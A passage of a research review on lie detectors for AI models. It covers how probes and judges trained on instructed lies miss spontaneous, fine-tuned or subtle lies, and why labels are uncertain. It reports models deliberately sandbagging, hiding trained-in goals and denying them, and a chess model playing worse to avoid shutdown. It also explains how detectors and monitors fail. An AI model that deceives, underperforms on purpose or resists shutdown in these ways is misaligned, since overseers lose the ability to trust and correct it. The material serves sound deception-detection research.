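Lies may also differ in how much the liar has at stake. Frank and Ekman argued in 1997 that high stakes make liars feel strong emotions, such as guilt or fear of being caught, which show in their faces and voices. If so, experiments with low stakes would underestimate what share of real lies a detector catches, and the corrected estimate of prevalence would be too high.

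*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003), a meta-analysis of 116 studies and 158 possible signs of lying, provides some support for this. Most of the signs had no clear link to lying, and the rest were usually weak. But the signs were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed or were lying about something they had done wrong. Liars' voices differed from truth-tellers' in pitch by 0.59 standard deviations when motivation was high, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when motivation was low. A detector based on pitch would therefore be close to useless on lies told with low motivation, whatever its sensitivity to those told with high motivation.

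The effect of motivation can depend on which part of a person's behaviour the detector uses. In a 1983 experiment by DePaulo, Lanier and Davis, observers who had access to nonverbal behaviour found motivated liars easier to catch than unmotivated ones, while observers who had only the words found them harder to catch.

Motivation can also affect people who are telling the truth. Hartwig and Bond describe a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which highly motivated people seemed more deceptive to observers whether or not they were lying. Higher stakes might therefore raise a detector's sensitivity and lower its specificity. When lies are rare, the loss of specificity would affect the estimate much more than the gain in sensitivity.

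### The polygraph in the laboratory and the field

The polygraph, which records bodily reactions such as sweating while an examiner asks questions, has been tested much more. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review for the US government, compared the polygraph's accuracy in laboratory experiments and in real criminal investigations, using an index equivalent to the AUROC. The median was 0.86 across 52 laboratory datasets (3,099 examinations) and 0.89 across seven field datasets (582 examinations).

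Individual studies varied much more than the medians suggest, so laboratory results may not carry over as well as they appear to. In laboratory studies with a false positive rate of about 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%. Some of this was chance, as half the datasets had 48 people or fewer, but the council judged the differences too large for chance alone. It looked for explanations in the test format, study quality and funding, with little success. At that false positive rate, if a researcher assumed the best study's sensitivity of 100% where the true figure was 43%, the corrected prevalence would be only 37% of its true value.

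The council also thought that both the laboratory and the field figures were probably too high. Laboratory examiners are usually better trained than field examiners, and they test people under clear-cut conditions, during or just after the event in question. Higher stakes could raise or lower accuracy, because a guilty person with more to lose may react more strongly, but so may an innocent person who fears a false accusation. Only one of the laboratory studies had stakes that mattered to people's lives outside the experiment, and it was too small to settle the question.

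The field studies have a different problem. They often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, and a suspect who fails the polygraph is more likely to confess. The National Research Council illustrates this with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass, a true sensitivity of 67%. If 30% of those who fail confess, but only 10% of those who pass, the researchers would have 70 confirmed guilty suspects, 60 of whom failed the test, and would report a sensitivity of 60/70, or 86%. With the same confession rates, a true sensitivity of 80% would look like 92%.

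In general, if people who fail are r times as likely to confess as people who pass, the reported sensitivity is

r·Se / (r·Se + 1 − Se).

At r = 3, a detector that really caught 9% of lies would seem to catch 23%. Reweighting by kind of lie would not remove this bias, because whether a case enters the study depends on the test result itself, even if every suspect told the same kind of lie. The bias makes lying look rarer than it is after correction. For a polygraph with a specificity of 0.90, using a sensitivity of 86% instead of the true 67% would make the corrected prevalence about a quarter too low.

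The field figure of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence that the polygraph works as well on real suspects as on volunteers. It is even weaker evidence about screening, where employers use the polygraph to check staff who are not suspected of anything specific. Examiners must ask general questions, such as whether an employee has had unauthorised foreign contacts, and employees may not be sure what counts as a truthful answer. The council found only one study of a real screening programme, and it was flawed. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), an update on the most widely debated polygraph method, found that the quality of the research had changed little since the council's review and that the review's main conclusions still stood.

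### Evidence that lies are equally detectable

The best evidence against this is Hartwig and Bond's meta-analysis, which covered 144 groups of people and 26,866 messages. Each of the underlying studies had combined two or more behaviours, such as hesitations and eye contact, to predict statistically who was lying. Hartwig and Bond compared how closely the predictions matched the truth, using a multiple correlation, R, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect prediction.

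The overall R was 0.52. It was 0.55 for highly motivated liars, 0.48 for moderately motivated ones and 0.54 for people with no special motivation, but these differences were not statistically significant. R also did not differ significantly by whether the liars were students, whether strong emotion accompanied the lie, or whether the lie was about feelings or facts. All the factors together did not significantly predict how detectable the lies were.

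The highly motivated liars all lied spontaneously in a natural setting, usually a criminal investigation, whereas most of the other lies came from experiments. The comparison was therefore, in effect, between real lies and laboratory ones, and the real lies were no harder to detect. However, there were only 16 groups of highly motivated liars, and Hartwig and Bond acknowledge that research on high-stakes lies is still limited.

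Hartwig and Bond suggest that the setting affects liars and truth-tellers alike. In a police interview, an innocent suspect wants to be believed as much as a guilty one does, so both may become more nervous, and the difference between them may stay about the same.

Their results still vary a lot between groups. A quarter of the groups had an R of 0.37 or less, a quarter had an R of 0.70 or more, and sampling error accounted for only 38% of the variance. This is fairly stable compared with most effects in social psychology, but not stable enough for a prevalence estimate, which depends on the error rates themselves.

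### How the findings could fit together

There are two reasons why lies could be equally detectable across settings while a detector's sensitivity still changed.

One is that researchers in the meta-analysis's studies fitted a new prediction to each group. They already knew who had lied, and chose the combination of behaviours that best separated the liars from the truth-tellers in that group. Hartwig and Bond adjusted for this advantage and estimated that the predictions would be about 68% accurate on new lies and truths. This adjustment corrects for overfitting but doesn't test whether a prediction fitted to students in a laboratory would work on suspects in a police station. A developer who validates a lie detector on one kind of lie and uses it on another can't refit it to the new kind.

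Suppose the score model is extended to two measures, hesitation and vocal pitch. Instructed lies average 3.6 on hesitation and 0 on pitch, spontaneous lies average 1.0 on hesitation and 3.6 on pitch, and honest statements average 0 on both. The two measures vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a false positive rate of 1%, separate detectors fitted to each kind of lie could catch at least 90% of that kind. A detector fitted only to instructed lies would use only hesitation and would catch 9% of spontaneous lies at the same false positive rate.

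This would also explain how individual signs of lying can get stronger with motivation, as DePaulo and colleagues found, while the best combination of signs detects lies no better. Some signs may become more useful as others become less so. Hartwig and Bond mention Porter and ten Brinke's proposal that high-stakes lies might come with different signs from low-stakes ones, but leave it to future research because they studied only how detectable the lies were.

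The other reason is that detectability can stay the same while the error rates at a fixed threshold change. A setting that makes both liars and truth-tellers more nervous may raise both groups' scores. Suppose honest responses and instructed lies in the original score model both score 0.5 higher in deployment. The gap between them stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But at a threshold of 2.33, sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.96 and specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.97. A true prevalence of 2% would then give a corrected estimate of 4.8%.

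A detector with 68% accuracy would not be much use for estimating a low prevalence. That accuracy corresponds to a gap of 0.93 standard deviations between the average scores of lies and truths, slightly less than the gap for spontaneous lies in the score model. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch about 8% of lies.

To test whether sensitivity carries over, researchers would have to fit a detector to instructed lies, fix its threshold, and then run it on lies that similar people had chosen to tell, along with truthful statements from the same setting. They would also have to establish who had lied without relying on the detector or on confessions it had prompted. This is hard with people but easier with AI models, because researchers can freeze a probe and run it on as many kinds of lie as they can collect.

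## AI lie detectors tested on instructed, spontaneous and trained-in lies

AI researchers have been training detectors on one kind of lie and testing them on others since at least 2023, when Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a classifier on instructed lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, it showed promise on lies unlike those in its training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose work Luikham extends, trained linear probes on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as one about insider trading, and the probes appeared to work well there too. Later studies have mostly been less encouraging, though some recent probes do catch lies very different from those they were trained on.

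### Spontaneous lies in a pooled score

The sensitivities of 9% and 2% in the earlier examples come from an appendix in which Hollinsworth and colleagues report their probe's results separately for each kind of lie. In their scenarios, a model has access to sensitive facts and a user asks a question related to them. The researchers usually instructed the model to deceive so that they could collect lies in its own words, but sometimes it lied without being instructed to.

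| | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in the test set | 2,979 | 2,928 |
| Spontaneous lies among them | 271 | 122 |
| AUROC for all lies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Share of spontaneous lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

The AUROC for all lies is an average of the AUROCs for instructed and spontaneous lies, weighted by how common each kind is. Only 4% of the 70B model's lies were spontaneous, so a probe that ranked every instructed lie above every honest response, but did no better than chance on spontaneous lies, would still have an AUROC of 0.98 for all lies.

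Spontaneous lies might also come from unusually difficult scenarios, so Hollinsworth and colleagues compared each lie with a truthful response to the same scenario. Instructed lies scored higher than the truthful responses 90% to 100% of the time. Spontaneous lies scored higher 61% of the time for the 8B model and 72% for the 70B model, so the gap between instructed and spontaneous lies remained.

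Turning these results into a prevalence error takes two assumptions. Suppose that the probe catches 95% of instructed lies, and that its specificity is 0.99 in both validation and deployment. A developer who validated it on the 8B model's mixture of lies would then measure a sensitivity of

(2,708 × 0.95 + 271 × 0.09) / 2,979 ≈ 0.87.

The same calculation for the 70B model gives 0.91. If all the lies in deployment are spontaneous, the corrected estimate is the true prevalence multiplied by

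(0.09 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.093 for the 8B model, and

(0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.91 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.011 for the 70B model.

The corrected estimate would be about a tenth of the 8B model's true lying rate and about a ninetieth of the 70B model's. If each model lied in 2% of its responses, the estimates would be 0.19% and 0.02%.

The assumed sensitivity of 95% makes little difference. At 80%, the correction would find 11% of the 8B model's lying instead of 9%. The assumed specificity matters much more, especially for the 70B model, because the probe flags 2% of its spontaneous lies and, by assumption, 1% of its honest responses. If the specificity were 98%, the probe would flag lies and honest responses at the same rate, and the estimate would be zero however often the model lied. The 2% is also imprecise, since it represents only two or three lies out of 122. If it was two, the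 correction would find about one lie in 140, and if it was three, about one in 60.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard the missed lies as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the lies are subtle and many mislead by omission, euphemism or selective framing. In one scenario, a religious leader asks a logistics system how safe his community's donation shipments have been, after an audit found that explosives had passed through undetected. The response labelled deceptive discloses the audit's finding in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the probe scores the two almost identically.

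This is a reasonable defence of the probe, but it doesn't help estimate how often the AI lies. A developer who counts such responses as lies needs to know what share of them the detector catches.

### What AUROC and balanced accuracy leave open

Few of these studies report sensitivity and specificity separately. More often they report AUROC or balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold. Balanced accuracy is enough to calculate J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. But it doesn't show how the errors divide between missed lies and false alarms, and that division can matter a great deal when lies are rare.

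Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios that contained a fact and asked it questions about that fact. Some prompts instructed the model to be honest or to deceive. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a judge labelled its answers. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at best 0.893 on spontaneous deception, although they could classify new instructed examples perfectly.

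Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a value of 0.893 could mean a sensitivity of about 0.80 and a specificity of about 0.99, or the reverse. Suppose a developer had found that the detector made no errors on instructed lies, and therefore left the flag rate uncorrected. If the model lied in 2% of its responses, the developer would estimate 2.6% in the first case and about 22% in the second.

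The 0.893 is also probably optimistic. Luikham got it by training the probe on the last token of the prompt and applying it to the response, which worked better than the other combinations. A developer with only instructed lies could not have known to choose that combination. When the probes also had to tell fabrications from omissions, those trained on instructed examples correctly classified 99.5% of honest responses but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Some of the misclassified lies may have been detected as deception but put in the wrong category, so the 16% and 39% are lower bounds on sensitivity. The study used one model and scenarios written by another, and the judge's labels matched a human's for 85% of fabrication labels and 82% of omission labels.

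AUROC is even less informative about how a detector behaves at a given threshold. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI took part in Aletheia's Quest, a lie detection competition run by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric. It reports that one of the organisers' baseline detectors, a probe, had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5 on one set of responses from Qwen 3.5. The probe ranked lies above honest responses fairly well, but J was zero at its threshold, so the correction could not have produced an estimate.

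The choice of threshold also affected one of the early results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the calibration examples, although the method as described used one average score per example. With the threshold set from those averages, sensitivity on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. A developer who used the original 96% to correct an estimate would underestimate prevalence by about a quarter, assuming a specificity of 0.99, even if the model and the kind of lie stayed the same.

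### Detectors tested on trained-in lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on instructed and trained-in lies. The first, which they call the Apollo probe, follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no to whether it has just lied. The third, which follows Pacchiardi and colleagues, looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth uses GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, which reads both the response and the reasoning behind it.

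For instructed lies, the researchers used 64 prompts that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction, and 64 that encouraged honesty. For trained-in lies, they fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. These included the models that hid what they believed about the user's gender, as well as some that invented citations and some that deliberately did badly at maths in English.

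When only sensitivity changes, the corrected estimate equals the true prevalence multiplied by J′/J, where J′ is the value of J in deployment, so balanced accuracies are enough to calculate the error. The last column below assumes that the developer validates on instructed lies, but that the lies in deployment are trained-in and make up 2% of responses.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | Corrected estimate |
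|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.11% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.97% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.4% |

The judge's 0.96 is the average for the two original models that the researchers fine-tuned, while the other detectors' figures are medians. Constant specificity is an assumption, because the researchers set the probes' thresholds to flag 1% of responses to ordinary requests, and the probes could flag a different share of honest answers to questions about hidden behaviour.

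The Apollo probe's AUROC on trained-in lies was 0.75, which suggests that it could still partly distinguish them from honest responses. But at its threshold, J was only 0.04. If its specificity was 0.99, it caught about 5% of the lies.

The judge would probably do worse in deployment than it did in this test. Cooney and colleagues kept a trained-in lie only if the model's reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief, so the judge always had evidence to find. They acknowledge that this favoured the judge. A lie that the model's reasoning did not reveal would be harder to catch.

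Their results broadly agree with those of Liars' Bench, a collection of instructed and trained-in lies that Kretschmar and colleagues released in November 2025. In many of its settings, both probes and detectors based on unrelated questions had balanced accuracy close to chance. The fine-tuned models may not have believed what they denied, which could explain some of the low accuracy.

Aletheia's Quest took its definition of lying from Liars' Bench and used two validation sets, Iris and Notus, with responses from the same three model families. The organisers' baseline judge had an average balanced accuracy of 0.82 on Iris and 0.54 on Notus. If its specificity was the same on both, a developer who used its error rates on Iris to correct an estimate for responses like those in Notus would get about 13% of the true lie rate. The teams didn't know what the sets contained, so it is hard to say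 why Notus was so much harder.

EleutherAI raised the average AUROC on Notus from 0.56 to 0.88 by having a small judge first answer the question without seeing the model's reply, then break the reply into claims and assess them. But the team refined its method over a month with repeated feedback from the same validation sets, so results on new lies could be worse. The organisers reserved hidden test data for the final ranking.

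Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had more success on seven of the hidden behaviours from Cooney and colleagues. They trained a larger probe, which reads six layers instead of one, on 163,016 labelled conversations. In the closest comparison, its median AUROC was 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Single-layer probes trained on the same conversations reached 0.74 to 0.86, so the larger design seems to account for roughly half the improvement or more.

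The probe could have a high AUROC and still miss most lies. In a harder test, the researchers removed the models' reasoning and added an eighth behaviour, in which a model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. The probe's median AUROC was 0.91. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each fine-tuned model so that the probe flagged at most 2% of that model's honest answers, and the median sensitivity was 40%. The probe's AUROC was almost the same for a model that promoted itself (0.90) and one that flattered Anthropic researchers (0.91), but it caught 17% of the first model's lies and 42% of the second's.

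Sensitivity ranged from 5% for the model that underperformed at maths to 94% for the one that promoted the cloud provider. If each model lied in 2% of its responses, and a developer corrected the estimates using the median sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%, the results would be 0.16% for the maths model and 4.8% for the cloud provider model. These differ by a factor of 30, even though both models came from the same original model and the thresholds kept their false positive rates about the same.

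### Detecting something other than the lie

These failures occur partly because a detector can learn something that only correlates with lying in its training data. If every dishonest example comes with an instruction to lie, a probe can do well by recognising the instruction.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with role-play. They asked three models factual questions under an ordinary assistant prompt and under prompts that gave them a persona with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks that the Moon landing was staged. Six existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer came with a persona prompt and every true one didn't, so a probe could succeed without detecting falsehood at all.

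The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 for the Did-You-Lie probe and from 0.86 to 0.44 for a probe based on one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training sets. In both probes' training data, the prompts told the model whether to be honest. By contrast, a probe trained on DolusChat, the dataset Hollinsworth and colleagues used, stayed at 0.90. DolusChat pairs true and false responses to the same prompt, so the prompt does not indicate which response is true.

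A probe can still rely on other shortcuts after one is removed. In another test, von Klinski and colleagues asked simple questions with a formatting rule, such as putting the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke the rule, while the wrong answer followed it. The DolusChat probe's AUROC was 0.03, so it almost always scored the correct answer as more dishonest than the wrong one. It was apparently responding to whether the model had followed the instruction. A probe like this might miss a lie that a model tells to satisfy its instructions.

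The researchers trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to give wrong answers, followed in some cases by wrong answers and in others by right ones. Its AUROC was 0.98 with the shared persona prompt, which suggests that better training data can fix at least some of the problem. But they define a lie by what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and a model playing a character might not be lying in the usual sense. The researchers also didn't identify every shortcut. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe did almost perfectly on all three tests for specific shortcuts, yet its AUROC with the shared persona prompt was only 0.17.

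A detector can also learn which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The classifiers detected 89% of the deceptive examples when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2% (95% confidence interval 0 to 8%) when all the text came from the same model. The classifiers could also tell one model's honest answers from another's.

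A developer monitoring a single model is in the second situation. Assuming a specificity of 0.99, a developer who corrected with the 89% figure would find about 1% of the sandbagging, or 8% at the top of the confidence interval. Lin and colleagues also checked whether a model behaved consistently across contexts. This check caught 67% with a false positive rate of 5%, so the deception was detectable, but not by the method that had looked best in the mixed evaluation.

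Judges can also take a different shortcut by relying on their own knowledge. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know. The reply was a lie only for the questions the model could answer. Three judges still told the two groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by working out whether they knew the answer themselves. That is sensible for trivia, but it wouldn't help with lies about things the judge can't know, such as the model's hidden goals. A judge's sensitivity could therefore be much higher on factual questions than on those lies.

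### Subtler lies

Shortcuts don't fully explain why probes did worse on spontaneous lies. In the study with 8B and 70B models, Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes trained on the original DolusChat responses, where true and false answers share a prompt, so the probes could not have learned to recognise an instruction to lie during training. These probes still did well on instructed lies, but they scored spontaneous lies higher than truthful responses to the same scenario only 54% of the time for the 8B model and 53% for the 70B model. Together with the examples, this suggests that the spontaneous lies were harder to tell from the truth.

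Subtlety could also explain Luikham's asymmetry. Luikham suggests that a probe trained on faint signs of deception might easily detect obvious ones, but not the other way around. Another possibility Luikham offers is that the spontaneous labels, which came from a judge and contained more errors, may have kept the probe from relying on details specific to one setting. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

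An omission may be both less blatant than a fabrication and different from it inside the model, so it is easy to confuse a lie's subtlety with its type. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports on about 2,000 probes and finds that those matched to a particular type of deception scored 0.108 AUROC higher on average. On one dataset about known facts, a well-matched probe raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. This counts against using a single detector for every kind of lie, but a developer needs to know which types of deception to expect to choose the right probes.

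Training on more varied data doesn't always help either. Cooney and colleagues trained a version of the Apollo probe on a wider range of deception, and its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original. Accuracy rose on some models and fell on others.

Sometimes a probe's scores are reversed rather than merely uninformative. EleutherAI ran five of its linear probes on a broad collection of datasets, and each gave lies significantly lower scores than honest responses on at least one dataset. If the probe flagged lies less often than honest responses at the threshold in use, an increase in lying would lower the corrected estimate.

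### Fine-tuning

Trained-in lies come from a model whose weights have been changed, and they are usually about different things than instructed lies, such as a secret belief instead of a trivia answer. Cooney and colleagues separated these two differences by giving an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B a prompt that told it the user's gender and told it to deny knowing, so that it lied about the same subject as the fine-tuned models.

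With the prompt, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already at chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so fine-tuning alone can't explain their failure on the fine-tuned models. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 with the prompt, about as well as on ordinary instructed lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that its drop on the fine-tuned models is consistent with an effect of fine-tuning.

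If so, fine-tuning doesn't make the lies undetectable. On the models with a secret belief about gender, the larger probe in *Telling FIBS* had an average AUROC of 0.95 with their reasoning included. Without it, the figures were 0.81 and 0.83, so some of the signal probably came from the reasoning, where the models discussed what they were hiding.

Earlier parts of the conversation can also affect detection. For the model that underperformed at maths, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance before the researchers asked about it. They suspect that without the example the model may not have believed that it had the hidden goal. A developer who measured sensitivity in one of these settings could not safely use that figure in the other.

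Both teams trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so a developer who kept the old probe after fine-tuning would take an additional risk. Training a model against a detector can also reduce the detector's sensitivity.

### Text the model did not write

Many validation sets contain responses written by people or other models. A probe can still read the tested model's activations as the model processes this text, but those activations may differ from the ones that occur when the model chooses to lie.

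Hollinsworth and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. Probes trained on the models' own responses scored spontaneous lies higher than the matching truthful responses 61% of the time for the 8B model and 72% for the 70B model, compared with 54% and 53% for probes trained on ready-made text. But the probes trained on the models' own responses still did far better on instructed lies than on spontaneous ones, so unfamiliar text can only be part of the explanation.

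*Telling FIBS* suggests that it may not be a serious obstacle for a probe with enough training data. Most of the models in that study produced none of the 163,016 training conversations, yet the probes detected many of the lies those models told.

### Where transfer worked

*Telling FIBS* reports some of its best results on lies the model was not instructed to tell. The researchers asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and had a judge model from a developer in another country label the answers. They kept each probe's threshold fixed at the level that flagged 5% of honest examples from the original dataset. For four Qwen models with 9 billion to 397 billion parameters, the larger probe caught 86% to 100% of the deceptive answers and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones.

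These cases were unusually clear because the researchers used only answers that the judge rated as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The excluded answers probably included the half-truths that a detector is most likely to miss. The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so the false positive rates could be quite different on other questions.

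In another test, a model first answered a multiple-choice question the same way all ten times. The researchers then added a note claiming the answer key gave a different answer, and collected cases where the model switched and defended the new answer without mentioning the key. They asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and supplied the reply "Yes". With the threshold fixed in advance, the larger probe caught 53% to 97% of these lies in all but the smallest models, with a false positive rate of 0 to 7%. Two simpler probes caught at most 42% without the model's reasoning.

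This shows that a probe can catch lies that can't be identified from the conversation alone, since only the model's earlier answers reveal what it believed. But the researchers knew to ask about the answer key. In deployment, a developer would have to guess what the model might be lying about or use a more general question. Even a sensitivity range of 53% to 97% is wide for estimating prevalence. With a specificity of 0.95, assuming a sensitivity of 97% when it was actually 53% would make the estimated rate of lying about half the true rate.

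On the political questions, all the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese model. At fixed thresholds, however, the larger probe caught every deceptive answer, while a simpler linear one caught 17%.

The larger probe made no mistakes on Kimi K3's honest answers either, but the correction would still have failed. The developer would expect a false positive rate of 5%, because the researchers set the threshold to produce that rate. If the model lied in 2% of its responses and the probe still classified every response correctly, the flag rate would be 2%. The correction would subtract five percentage points for false alarms that never happened and return a negative estimate.

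## Validation examples that may not be lies

All of these sensitivities depend on whether researchers labelled the right responses as lies. A lie requires the model to believe the opposite of what it says, and nobody can observe a belief directly. Cooney and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. It may be lying, but it may also have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence without any sense that it is false. If a validation set contains many responses like this, the measured sensitivity is wrong even if nothing changes between validation and deployment.

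### Why the labels are uncertain

Smith and colleagues argue that the lack of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to research on deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three problems with labelling it.

One reason a validation example may not be a lie is that the response can be a reflex. In one example, a model summarises loan applications, and a second copy of the model reads the summaries and decides on the loans. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The summaries might look the same whether the model is planning to get its bias past the monitor or has just picked up a habit of describing some nationalities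 more harshly.

Other examples may be role-play rather than lies. MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, includes a scenario where the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK's procedure would label this response dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. When they asked Gemini who had most likely written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

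von Klinski and colleagues count role-played falsehoods as lies, because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. Either choice is defensible, but a developer has to make the same choice in validation and deployment. If the validation lies are mostly role-play and the developer wants to know how often the model lies outside role-play, the measured sensitivity is for the wrong kind of response.

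The third problem is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept to this identity unless they questioned it at length with convincing evidence or used prompts that resembled jailbreaks. But after a MASK scenario, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again, and the same request worked when the prompt had told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. They conclude that the prompt without "pretend" probably changed the model's belief about itself, so its claim to be Qwen would be an honest mistake.

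Liars' Bench has a similar setting, in which a model counts as lying if it claims the opposite of its established self-description. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) still uses this setting's labels to test whether probes can detect kinds of lie they were not trained on.

Fine-tuned models can also have beliefs that depend on context. The 94% sensitivity in *Telling FIBS* for the model that promotes a cloud provider comes from conversations with business customers, the only users it was trained to steer. When free users asked about the goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials, at the same false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not, in a sense, believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, those denials are honest and the probe was right not to flag them, but otherwise it missed almost every lie. The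 probe's scores can't show which is true, because their accuracy is in question.

### Proposed workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and think that none is enough on its own.

Researchers can try to detect known falsehoods rather than deceptive intent, following Cooney and colleagues' definition of lying. Known falsehoods are easier to collect than examples of strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believed. Role-play also remains a problem because it is unclear whether a line of fiction is false.

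Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced this problem by training on lies that contradict a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. They estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong, treating Claude Fable 5's judgement as correct. But someone could find most of these lies by reading the conversation, and developers most need probes for lies that can't be found that way.

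Labels can be wrong even when the facts are in the conversation. In another MASK scenario, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know. The model admits to a minor pest problem, but makes up that the pests are nowhere near the sanctuary and that a pest control company is dealing with them. MASK labels this honest because the model did not deny the one fact the benchmark checks. A judge that read the whole transcript labelled it a lie, and Smith and colleagues agreed.

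They think a current model's written reasoning is sound evidence of deception when the model states an intention to deceive. But this method labels any deception that the model doesn't write about as honest, so a detector that only recognised talk about deceiving would look as good as a real deception detector.

Fine-tuning a belief into a model does not guarantee that the model holds it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available fine-tuned models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. One earlier model, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time on new questions where gender mattered. Cooney and colleagues' own models acted on the intended belief 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with the other. Even a model that fully held the belief would not score 100%, because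 the questions could be answered without using the belief.

Asking the model is not a reliable check either. Many of these test models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The ordinary version confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them, although nobody had trained it to have any of the four.

Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about studying models that act as agents, since an agent's actions can contradict what it says. But realistic cases have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all. The last workaround is to train detectors on simple lies and hope they also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work, but researchers would need trustworthy examples of strategic deception to find out.

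### What happened when researchers reviewed their labels

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. They first asked a question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, they treated the second as a possible lie. In one setting, they warned a chess-playing model that it would be permanently shut down if its rating got too high, and it chose a worse move than it had without the warning.

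GPT-5 then reviewed the possible lies with access to the correct answers, and this review changed about 25% of the labels. Labels were least stable for "self-sycophancy", in which a model judges a message differently when it appears to be the model's own, with 46% unstable.

Part of the problem was that a model can give different answers to the same question. When researchers add a user's opinion to the prompt, the answer sometimes moves towards or away from that opinion by chance. The original labels counted every move towards the user's opinion as sycophancy.

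The reviewed labels are probably better, but Hopkins and colleagues still find them hard to trust. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples, eight of ten factual lies and seven of ten misleading explanations. These samples are too small to give a useful estimate of the remaining error rate.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify transcripts as lies or truths, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. This was barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned, and more training did not close the gap. Detectors did better on new lies that superficially resembled the old ones. For example, training on one kind of lie in which a model denies having an ability helped with deliberate underperformance at chess, but training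 on factual lies did not help with role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations, all of which cast doubt on the labels:

- The model may not know why it gave its answer. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option leads the model to choose it, and the model then justifies the choice without mentioning the star. If it has no access to the star's influence, the justification is false but not a lie.
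- Some of the responses may be reflexes, such as agreeing with the user whenever the model is unsure.
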